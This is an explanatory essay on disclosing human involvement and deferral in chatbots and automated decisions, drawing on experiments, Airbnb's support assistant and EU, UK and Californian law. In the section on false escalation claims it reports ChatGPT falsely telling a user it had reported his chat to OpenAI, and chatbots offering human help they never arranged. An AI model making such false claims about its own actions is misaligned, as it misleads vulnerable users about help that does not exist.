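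The notice may also add less work for staff today. The 2019 chatbot matched each message to a list of known requests, so it handled a short phrase like "wrong bill" better than a polite paragraph. Modern language models handle polite paragraphs well, so the same notice might not raise the workload of an insurer's staff by 70%.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for the psychological cause by asking 288 people to contact a company about an unexpectedly high phone bill. Some participants saw the same notices, followed by a 50-second pause to imitate an employee stepping in, though no employee took part. Either notice made people more concerned about the impression they were making (about 3.5 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.7 without a notice), and this concern partly explained why they wrote in a more human style.

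People may ask a machine naive or embarrassing questions that they would not ask a stranger, which is a reason to tell them at the start of a chat that a human may be involved. If the notice appears only when an employee steps in, the employee can already see what they wrote. Most participants in the second experiment said they would want to know about human involvement, and many said they would feel fooled and lose trust in a company that had hidden it.

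A follow-up experiment with 410 people made a rare comparison between giving a reason and leaving it out. The original notices implied that an employee would step in because the chatbot didn't know the answer. In the follow-up, some people saw neutral wording instead, such as "If the situation requires". How people wrote did not differ significantly between the two versions. Knowing that a person might read their messages evidently mattered more than knowing why. But the follow-up looked only at writing style, and a reason could still affect whether customers wait patiently or send the document needed to settle their case.

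### Offers of help and actual transfers

A chatbot can mention human help without arranging it. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Airbnb dealt with this problem in its support assistant. In the old design, one language model decided what to do and wrote the reply in a single step, so it could write "an agent can help" without having decided to transfer the user.

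In the new design, a large model makes the decisions, and a smaller one writes the reply. To transfer a user to a human, the large model has to call an escalation tool, which records a reason code. The smaller model can explain the transfer but cannot start one, and separate software checks the reply before the user sees it.

Airbnb compared the designs in early 2026, with 1,328 users on the old one and 1,346 on the new. The share of responses that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share that sent users to a person after they asked for one fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. But the rate of actual handovers to staff changed little, from 8.56% to 8.20%.

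The offers of human help that disappeared with the old chatbot had apparently led to few transfers. A company that counts escalations by searching chats for phrases such as "speak to an agent" could therefore see its count fall by three-quarters while its staff's workload stayed the same.

Zhao and colleagues take the steady handover rate as evidence that the new design does not keep people from getting help. It is some evidence, but an average can stay level while different people get through. An offer also tells users that a person is available, which some would not otherwise know. Of the offers that the new design replaced with an answer, 12.9% concerned check-in or access and 8.8% an unresponsive host. A guest outside a locked door may reasonably want a person even if the chatbot has a suitable help page. Reviewers of the new system also listed missed escalations among its main errors.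 (Where the law gives someone a right to a human decision, the offer isn't optional anyway.)

The reason codes could improve the remaining messages. When the escalation tool records why it transferred a user, the smaller model can state that reason instead of inventing one. Airbnb's test did not examine whether users benefit from seeing the reason.

### False claims of escalation

A chatbot that offers help that never comes wastes a customer's time. Falsely saying that it has already alerted someone is worse, because the user may stop looking for help elsewhere.

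The best-known case involves Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had made a major mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full conversation. According to Fortune (2025), he found that ChatGPT had told Brooks more than once that it had reported the chat to OpenAI for feeding his delusions and distress. This was false, and OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no means of filing such a report. Brooks was shaken and felt deeply betrayed.

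These messages gave both a deferral status and a reason. The reason was accurate, since the conversation was reinforcing a delusion, but the status was false. The plausible reason probably made the false status more convincing. It also gave Brooks grounds to think people at OpenAI now knew about the conversation and would act if something was wrong.

A language model can write "I've reported this" even if it has no tool for reporting. Instructing it to be honest may help, but companies can also take control of the claim away from the model. In Airbnb's design, the model that writes the reply can't create an escalation through wording alone. This may not prevent every empty promise. In a test on past conversations, Airbnb's classifiers flagged a risk of false promises at the same rate, 1.2%, under this design and the design it was compared with, though that category may include other kinds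 of promises.

A stronger safeguard would be for the interface to confirm the transfer outside the chatbot's own text, with a reference number the user can check. The support system has to generate the number, because a language model could invent one. The company could then compare the chatbot's claims of escalation with the log of real transfers. If a claim has no matching entry, the user may be relying on a transfer that never happened.

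### General assistants that decline

General assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT often have no staff to transfer a user to. When they decline a request, they can help most by making that clear and suggesting where else the user could go.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict what it helps with. As a basic protection for users, Claude should still tell them by default what it can't help with, so they can seek help elsewhere, though it doesn't have to say why. It should also direct them to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so and not pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best work.

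The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, likewise allow a model to refuse without giving reasons, particularly when a business has given it confidential instructions. In that case, the model should not reveal the instructions or confirm or deny what they contain. If users may harm themselves, the Model Spec says the model should encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, ideally ones for where they live.

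Both companies therefore put more weight on telling users that the chatbot can't help and where to go instead than on explaining why. That is sensible in an emergency, when a user needs a phone number more than an explanation of company policy. It works less well for ordinary requests. If the insurer's chatbot says only that it can't discuss the kitchen claim, the customer can't tell whether the subject is off limits, the chatbot lacks access to the file, or the claim is in trouble. Saying "I don't have access to claim decisions, but the claims team does" reveals nothing confidential and lets the customer know that the refusal isn't a sign of trouble with the claim.

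### Human review and changes of model

Staff may also read a conversation without joining it. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm other people, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers. The reviewers can ban the account, and OpenAI may refer the case to the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

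Users can learn from a public announcement that their chats may be reviewed, but not whether anyone has read a particular one. Announcing every review could help someone who is planning an attack avoid detection. Most users have more need to know the general rule before they type anything personal, just as Lisa's customers could learn at the start that an employee might read their messages. The assistant should also be able to state the rule accurately when asked. Brooks's chatbot described a review that did not exist, and a chatbot that promised nobody would ever read a conversation would be equally misleading.

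An assistant can also pass a conversation to another model. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons for longer before answering, even if the user had chosen a different one. The head of ChatGPT said the chatbot would tell users which model was active if they asked. Only people who already suspect a change would think to ask, and a user in distress is unlikely to. A short notice could prevent confusion when the tone of the replies shifts, but it should make clear that the new model is still software, so that users don't think a person has taken over.

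## Telling people whose cases go to human review

Someone who applies for a loan, makes an insurance claim or posts on social media may never deal directly with the software that refers their case to staff. Often the only sign of a referral is a longer wait than expected.

The customer with the ruined kitchen floor might want to know:

- **Has a person taken over?** Without a notice, the customer can't tell a referral from a lost file.
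- **Why?** The answer determines whether it is worth finding a plumber.
- **Who will decide?** The customer needs somewhere to send the plumber's report, and may want to know whether this person can overrule the software.
- **How long will it take?** A family with no kitchen floor has to decide whether to pay for temporary repairs.
- **Does it count against me?** The handler might begin with a suspicion, or the referral might stay on file and affect the next claim.

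Insurers could easily overlook the last question because they know most referrals are routine, but a customer whose neighbour got paid in four minutes doesn't know that.

### What the law requires

Most of the relevant laws give people a right to learn about decisions. A referral comes before the decision, so these laws barely cover it.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | What people must be told | Must they get the reason for a referral? |
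|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 13–15 and 22 | Applies | How a solely automated decision works | Generally not, if a person really decides |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | That they are subject to a high-risk AI system | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Applies, but its present reach is unclear | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Perhaps, as part of the AI's role |
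| EU Digital Services Act, Articles 17 and 20 | Applies | Why a platform restricted their content, and whether it used automation | No |
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Applies | Information about significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | No |
| California's 2025 privacy regulations | Duties begin in January 2027 | How technology that replaces human decision-making is used | No |

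The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", both when it obtains the person's data and on request.

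Suppose the handler studies the photographs, calls the customer and then refuses the claim. The customer has received the human judgement that the GDPR protects. But because the decision was not solely automated, the insurer does not owe the customer the explanation it would have owed if software alone had refused the claim.

A decision can still fall under these rules when a person makes it at the end of the process. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered SCHUFA, a German agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. The court held that SCHUFA's score is itself an automated decision if the banks that buy it give it a determining role in granting credit. An insurer whose handlers simply confirmed the software's provisional result would face a similar argument.

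In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

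An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check them. The CJEU instead held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that neither a complex formula nor an account of every step would meet that standard. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations researchers have developed for deferrals.

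The ruling concerns the reasons for a result, and neither case settles whether a referral could itself be a decision with significant effects. A two-day wait for a kitchen floor probably wouldn't qualify, but a benefits office that stops someone's only income while their case waits for review might find it harder to argue that the referral had no significant effect.

People may also be able to get the reason through an access request. Subject to the rights of others, the GDPR entitles them to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, whether or not the organisation has made an automated decision. If the insurer's software records "possible duplicate claim" against a customer's name, that note is probably personal data, so a request might reveal a reason that the insurer had no duty to volunteer.

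These GDPR rules could change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but a first compromise among national governments dropped the proposed change to Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by the digital rights group EDRi. In August 2026, the European Parliament had not yet taken a position and the existing rules remained fully in force, the business association EACCNY reported.

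The AI Act comes closer to covering referrals because it does not require the decision to be solely automated. Under Article 86, in the AI Act Service Desk's official text, people can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

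A bank's software might score a loan application and leave the decision to an employee, who sees the score and refuses the loan. To describe the software's role honestly, the bank would surely have to mention that the software passed the case on. It is less clear that the bank must also explain why, since it could accurately say "the system produced a score, and an employee decided". If the software had withheld its score and contributed nothing else, the decision might not be based on its output, and Article 86 might not apply.

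Article 86 probably doesn't cover the kitchen claim. VDE, a German technology association, lists the high-risk uses for banks and insurers as checking creditworthiness and assessing and pricing risk in health and life insurance. The kitchen claim requires deciding whether a pipe burst, which is not on that list.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act. The rules that classify systems as high-risk, and most duties attached to them, now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because none of the exceptions in the amended timetable, reproduced in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, covers it. But it gives rights only against high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply. Systems already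 in use before December 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The wording of Article 86 would support a loan applicant who relied on it today, but the applicant could expect a dispute about whether it covers the bank's system.

The postponement also affects two duties that directly concern human review. Article 14 requires designers to make high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, and *Article 26*, also published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires organisations to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would help an applicant who doubts that the reviewer can overrule the software. Article 26 also requires organisations to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. A recital, reproduced by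 the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that this notice should include the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation, but recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties of their own. A bank could include all of this in its application form and never tell an applicant that their case had been referred to a person.

**The Digital Services Act** requires online platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or hide a post for breaking the law or the platform's rules. The platform must say whether it used automation to detect the post or make the decision. If software sends a post to a moderator who leaves it up, the platform doesn't have to tell the user. If the platform hides the post during the review, it may have to provide a statement, but that would explain why the post is hidden, not why the software left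 the decision to a moderator. Users can also complain, and the platform must not decide complaints using automation alone.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. The safeguards now cover significant decisions with no "meaningful human involvement", and include information about the decision and a chance to contest it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* shows that anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A handler who approves the result of profiling without reading the file might therefore not count as meaningfully involved.

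**California's regulations** cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. They, too, largely stop applying when a person makes the decision, provided that person understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the result.

*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people need explanations without having to ask for them. For example, people can't complain about poor human oversight if they don't know how the organisation used the system. If a company believes it owes no explanation, BEUC wants it to explain its refusal within a short deadline. This is a campaigning position, and it concerns decisions that have already gone against someone. The case for volunteering information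 is in one way stronger for referrals, because a customer who learns in time that a document is missing can still change the outcome.

### Whether human review seems fairer

Experiments suggest that whether the words "a person will decide" reassure people depends on the kind of decision. Min Kyung Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, asked people online to judge four management decisions and varied whether a human or an algorithm had made them. For mechanical tasks such as scheduling, people found human and algorithmic decisions equally fair. For tasks they thought needed human skills, such as hiring, they found the algorithm's decisions less fair, partly because they believed it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements.

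By this logic, human review should seem fairer for the kitchen claim, which requires interpreting ambiguous evidence, than for checking whether a policy was in force. But Lee compared decisions made entirely by a person with decisions made entirely by software. A referred claim involves both, and the customer may not know how much of the judgement is human.

For *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues had people choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. These preferences came partly from hope of a favourable outcome, since participants associated a fair review with a better chance of getting one.

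These preferences concern appeals after a decision. A referral before any decision may feel different, because the software, not the customer, has chosen to involve a human, and the customer may feel singled out. The findings do suggest that a notice should offer the customer a way to contribute as well as saying that a human is involved. They can't show whether people who wait a week for a handler and then get a refusal still think the process was fair.

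### When to say less

The strongest case for withholding a reason is that some people would use it to cheat. A dishonest customer who learns from the notice that the claim exceeded the £2,000 limit for automatic payment can claim £1,950 next time. One who learns that the photograph's date did not match the reported date of the leak can edit the date next time. The law also sometimes forbids disclosure. For instance, banks in the EU and the UK generally may not tell customers that they have reported suspected money laundering.

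Several of the laws above allow for this. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to send statements of reasons to people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk. California's regulations let businesses leave out information that would weaken their defences against fraud. The GDPR lets legislators restrict the right to an explanation if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

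Companies also cite trade secrets, as the agency did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The CJEU rejected a national rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. The GDPR's recitals also say that trade secrets should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". A court would look at a referral notice differently from a credit score, but the principle makes sense for both. An insurer can withhold a sensitive detail and still tell the customer who will decide and when.

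Some reasons are also hard to abuse. A customer who learns that the insurer needs a plumber's report can exploit that only by sending one, which is what the insurer wants. The customer could forge the report, but a handler has to guard against forgery anyway.

When the specific reason is sensitive, the insurer can often give a general one, such as "Some claims need a person to check the details before we pay." This works only if customers who aren't under suspicion receive it too. Suppose that out of 100 referred claims, 60 lack evidence, 30 are above the payment limit and 10 show signs of fraud. If only the last 10 customers get the general wording, they can work out that they are under suspicion. If the 30 customers with large claims get it as well, only one recipient in four is suspected of fraud. Those 30 lose little by not hearing the specific reason, because they could not have done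 anything about the limit.

Giving only a general reason can still harm an honest customer whom the system has flagged by mistake. The customer's records may include a false claim made by someone else with the same name, and the customer can't correct an error they don't know about. The handler can ask about the fact without revealing the rule that made it suspicious, for example by saying, "Our records show a claim from this address in 2023. Was that yours?" An insurer should not refuse to ask such a question merely for convenience.

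### A notice for the kitchen claim

The insurer could send the customer something like this:

> We haven't decided your claim yet. Our software confirmed that your policy was in force but couldn't determine from your photographs whether the pipe burst or leaked slowly, so Maria Jensen, a claims handler, will decide. This is not a refusal, and the referral doesn't count against you. Maria will write to you by Friday 12 March. A plumber's report on the cause would help, but if you can't get one, you can reply to this message and describe what happened. You can also reply to ask how we used software in your claim. If you disagree with Maria's decision, you can ask for another handler to review it.

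The insurer has to make sure each line of the message is true. The stated reason has to match the system's record of why it deferred. "Doesn't count against you" is true only if the insurer doesn't treat referrals as a warning sign when it prices the next policy, and if Maria doesn't take the deferral as a reason to doubt the customer's honesty. For a claim above the payment limit, the insurer would replace the reason with the general wording and leave out the mention of the plumber.

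The date needs the most care. If the queue grows after a storm, the insurer should write again before Friday with a new date, so that the customer doesn't have to guess whether the missed deadline means a refusal.

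## How explanations change trust

People can trust an AI system more and still make worse decisions. Asking handlers and customers how much they trust the system is the easiest way for an insurer to check whether giving reasons for deferrals helps, but it isn't enough on its own. Most of the evidence on explanations also comes from systems that gave an answer, so it applies only partly to deferral.

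### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I trust this model". They measure reliance by counting how often people follow the system's advice and how often they override it. When the answer is a number, they measure the difference between the person's figure and the system's.

Counts of how often people follow advice include people who would have reached the same answer anyway. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked people yes-or-no medical questions. Those who saw an AI system's answers gave the same answer 80.9% of the time, but those who never saw them did so 58.4% of the time. Seeing the answers therefore raised agreement by only about 22 percentage points. Counts of overrides are no easier to interpret, as the studies of prescribing alerts show.

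People often act against their stated beliefs about whether an AI system is better at a task than they are. Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, had 160 people estimate the calories in 15 plates of food. After seeing an AI assistant's answer, participants ticked a box if they thought it could estimate better than they could, then chose whose answer to submit. In 28% to 41% of rounds, depending on the kind of explanation, they submitted the answer of the party they had rated lower. These rates may be too high because the researchers took an unticked box to mean that participants rated themselves higher, and because participants had to choose even when both answers were the same.

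Trust ratings also depend on when researchers ask for them. In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf, 2016), 15 students and university staff corrected a program that labelled passages of an interview transcript, and rated their trust in it at intervals over 60 to 90 minutes. Trust rose among participants who saw explanations, then returned to its starting level as they noticed more errors. Participants who saw no explanations lost trust over the session and complained that they couldn't tell how the program worked. The overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the paper describes only two people from each in detail. The program never deferred to a human, but a handler's trust could easily shift in the same way over a day's work, and a single survey at the end would not show the change.

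A deferral often gives claims handlers no advice to follow or override, so an insurer would have to measure their reliance on the system indirectly, for instance by checking whether they redo work it has already finished. To learn whether giving a reason for the deferral helps, the insurer would also need to know how many deferred claims the handlers decide correctly.

### More trust and worse decisions

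Suppose the insurer's system recommends paying or refusing each of 100 claims, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Handlers make the final decision. Since there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. The insurer then adds an explanation to each recommendation.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 | 76 |
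| Right recommendations overridden | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 14 | 8 |
| **All recommendations accepted** | 78 | 88 |
| **Right decisions** | 86 | 84 |

Handlers accept ten more recommendations, and would probably report more trust if someone asked. But the insurer gains four right decisions and loses six.

In this example, explanations raise acceptance of right recommendations by 5 percentage points and of wrong ones by 30. If those effects stayed the same, explanations would improve decisions only when the system was right more than about 86% of the time, the point at which the gain (0.86 × 5) roughly equals the loss (0.14 × 30). If the system would be right on only half of the claims it defers, showing handlers its answer with a persuasive explanation would lead to 12 or 13 fewer right decisions per 100 deferred claims. In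 the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, showing predictions on deferred photographs did harm even without an explanation.

### Explanations that make a system look competent

The numbers in the example are invented, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern. In the study, 1,626 people recruited online judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so each could correct the other's mistakes. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most supported the answer.

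On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When people also saw highlighted words explaining the AI's answer, their accuracy was 88%, which was not a significant change. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

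The exception was book reviews, where people who saw explanations did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious, so participants learned to be wary. Explanations may therefore do the most harm when people can't easily spot the error, which is likely in deferred cases.

One version of the experiment resembled deferral. When the AI's confidence was below a threshold, the screen also highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer. In each set of 50 reviews, 25 fell below the threshold, including seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed with the AI less on these reviews, as the researchers intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Bansal and colleagues point out that people who doubt an answer still have to work out the right one. A handler who receives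 a deferred claim with arguments on both sides could have the same difficulty, although there would be no AI answer to resist.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that gave people wrong explanations. The 218 participants rated six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk. A system had scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100%. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

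The inaccurate scores came with bars that were also too low. The researchers expected this to expose the error, since participants could see from the CV that an applicant with a low bar for English was fluent. Instead, people who saw the charts kept their ratings closer to the wrong scores than people who saw no chart. They also felt they understood the system better (3.04 compared with 2.58 on a five-point scale), but their stated trust was almost the same, so a questionnaire on trust would not have detected the harm.

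The harmful effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, and the experiment used only one kind of chart. Participants also resisted the wrong scores to some extent, since their ratings differed from those scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 for the accurate ones.

Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people may follow a system more closely just because it offers an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. Their experiment can't confirm this, because no participant saw an explanation without meaningful content. But they cite work by Lockey and colleagues in which even nonsensical explanations led people to trust inaccurate systems.

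A bad reason for a deferral would do a different kind of harm from a bad reason for an answer, because there is no wrong answer for the handler to accept. An empty reason, such as "This claim needs further assessment", gives the handler no idea what to check. A misleading one could send the handler to the wrong part of the file. If the message cites unclear photographs when the real problem is a gap in the policy dates, the handler may study the photographs, resolve the question about the pipe, and pay a claim that the policy didn't cover.

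### Expressions of doubt

Explaining why a system deferred usually reveals a weakness, which could make the system seem honest. Mehrotra and colleagues compared several ways of disclosing such weaknesses. Some participants saw explanations that began by stressing honesty and described how unsure the assistant was. Others saw warnings about possible bias, for example that the people who had labelled the ingredients of an Indian curry were all from Western countries and none was a chef.

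The researchers called trust appropriate when participants believed in the better estimator and chose it. Trust was appropriate in 55% of rounds with the bias warnings, 43% with the honesty explanations and 42% with a plain explanation. But stated trust grew and recovered best with the honesty explanations, so an organisation that judged explanations by trust scores alone would have picked the wrong ones. The bias warnings and honesty explanations were almost equally long, so length doesn't account for the difference. A bias warning may work better because it gives a specific cause for doubt that people can compare with their own knowledge.

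Language models can express doubt in ordinary words. Kim and colleagues asked 404 people eight medical questions. Some saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions, and everyone could use other sources. For one group, a random half of the AI's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". This group agreed with the system less often than people who saw its answers without such phrases (74.8% compared with 80.9%) and was right more often (72.8% compared with 63.9%). Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

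The trust measures gave different results here too. First-person doubt did not change how trustworthy people thought the system was, at about 3.9 out of 5, but it reduced their willingness to use it from 3.25 to 2.91. It may also have made them more careful in general. Even on answers that expressed no doubt, people in this group were right 73.6% of the time, compared with 63.9% for people who never saw any doubt.

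Every answer in the experiment contained a "yes" or "no", so the system never deferred. But one group had no access to the system, which allows a rough comparison between an answer that expresses doubt and no answer.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the system was right | Accuracy when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An answer, in the group that saw no doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| An answer that began with first-person doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
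| No answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Expressing doubt reduced the damage from wrong answers, but withholding those answers would have reduced it further. On these figures, an answer expressed with doubt is better than no answer only if the system is right more than about 53% of the time. That threshold is very uncertain, because the analysis was exploratory and the people who saw no answer did not know that a system existed. Telling them that a system had deferred might have changed how they worked.

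The phrase "I'm not sure" doesn't explain the system's doubt, so participants guessed at the reason, as users may when a system defers to a human without explanation. Of the 186 participants who saw the system express some form of doubt, 102 thought it had been unable to answer, for instance because its sources conflicted. A few suspected it of avoiding blame or trying to seem human.

Exact wording greatly affects how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% when it began "I'm sure it's". These phrases introduced answers rather than deferrals, but an insurer whose messages combine a deferral with a tentative view ("probably a slow leak") should expect the choice of adverb to influence the handler's decision.

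Kim and colleagues collected their data in September 2023, using answers adapted from that summer's version of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. People who have since read thousands of hedged answers may pay less attention to the hedging.

### Explanations that reveal a limit

A reason can also show people where a system tends to fail. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) tested this with 75 people from a Dutch retailer and the University of Amsterdam. A model predicted monthly sales for the retailer's shops, and about 4% of its predictions were badly wrong. For each large error, 44 participants saw a table of the shop's most important figures and, for each figure, the range in which the model would have predicted reasonably well. In one example, a shop had spent about 18,160 on advertising, while the range was 8,290 to 15,322.

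These participants correctly answered 81.1% of questions about the model's behaviour. They agreed more strongly than the other 31 that they understood why it made large errors. But they did not trust it significantly more, think better of its performance, or show more support for using it. Körber and colleagues found similar results when they explained takeover requests to drivers afterwards.

This result doesn't necessarily mean the explanations failed. They may have led people to trust the model less for shops with unusual figures and more for the rest, which a single question about trusting "this model" can't detect. The study was also small, and the researchers recruited the comparison group later, so they could have missed a modest effect.

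The method needs the actual sales figures to calculate the ranges, so it can explain an error afterwards but can't explain a deferral at the time. As future work, Lucic and colleagues propose letting the model abstain when a shop's figures are unusual and measuring the effect on trust. In their data, all five of the most important figures were out of range for 48% of the large errors, but also for 24% of the reasonable predictions. A model that abstained in all such cases would withhold about a quarter of its predictions, and only about 8% of those would have been badly wrong. "This shop's figures are unusual" would be a true reason for abstaining, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the model would have failed.

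### Broken expectations

People pay more attention to an explanation when something has surprised them. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) studied this with 103 students in an online course, who graded their own essays and one another's. The self-assigned grades let Kizilcec identify students who received a lower grade than they expected. An algorithm adjusted the peer grades to correct for harsh or inaccurate graders. Students were randomly assigned to see only their final grade, the grade with a short description of the adjustment, or both of these plus the original peer grades. They then rated their understanding of the process, its fairness and accuracy, and their trust in their peers, and Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a score from 0 to 6.

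| What students saw | Trust after a disappointing grade | Trust after an expected grade |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, description and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

The description removed the gap in trust between disappointed students and the rest, but also showing the original grades brought it back. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures either confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result.

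The three versions differed in kind as well as amount, so the results don't show that a medium amount of information is best. The description was about the procedure, while the original grades were about the result, and a longer account of the procedure might have done no harm. The gap closed partly because trust was lower among students who got the grade they expected (3.70 compared with 4.18), though Kizilcec found no significant effect of the explanation on these students. The exact figures are unreliable because each cell of the table averages about 17 students.

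These students had all received a result, while a customer whose claim goes to a handler is still waiting for one. The customer may be just as surprised, though, because they expected payment within minutes. A sentence on how the insurer decides such claims seems to address that surprise better than a list of scores, but more detail is worthwhile if it tells the customer what to send.

Surprise can be useful to the person deciding a case. In the job-applicant experiment, people trusted accurate scores more than inaccurate ones (2.97 compared with 2.53 out of 5), and how unexpected each score seemed accounted for essentially all of that difference. Participants rated surprise and trust at the same time, so the analysis can't show that one caused the other. Still, it suggests that a good reason for deferral might be written to surprise the reader. "The customer reported the leak on 3 March,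 but the photographs are from January" would make a handler look again, while "dates inconsistent" might not.

### Learning what a signal is worth

A system's confidence can be misleading in a consistent way, and people can learn to correct for it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and learned the answer immediately. There were equal numbers of each colour, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. Each participant did this 50 times with one of four versions of the AI, all of which were right half the time.

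| The AI's confidence | Correct guesses in the first 10 rounds | Correct guesses in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when the AI was right) | 42% | 69% |

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers used a model with two quantities. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

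log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. After each round, both shift in proportion to how wrong the person's expectation was. When the AI's reported confidence, c, is 50%, the last term is zero, so v depends only on b. People who had the overconfident AI began with a b of 0.62, which means they thought it was right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence. By the end, b was −1.9, and they thought it was right about 13% of the time at that confidence. As well as losing trust, they had become more sensitive to differences in the AI's confidence.

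A single trust score would not have shown this improvement. The reversed signal was much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of the people given that signal were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers did not study deferral, because the AI in their experiment always gave an answer. Handlers might learn in the same way how much to trust a reason such as "the evidence is evenly balanced", and adjust if the system gives it too readily. But the participants found out at once whether the AI was right, and the experiment took about nine minutes. A handler may wait months to learn that a decision was wrong, or never find out, because customers rarely complain when an insurer pays a claim it should have refused. If the insurer had experts re-decide a sample of deferred claims to check for alert fatigue, it could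 also tell handlers the results.
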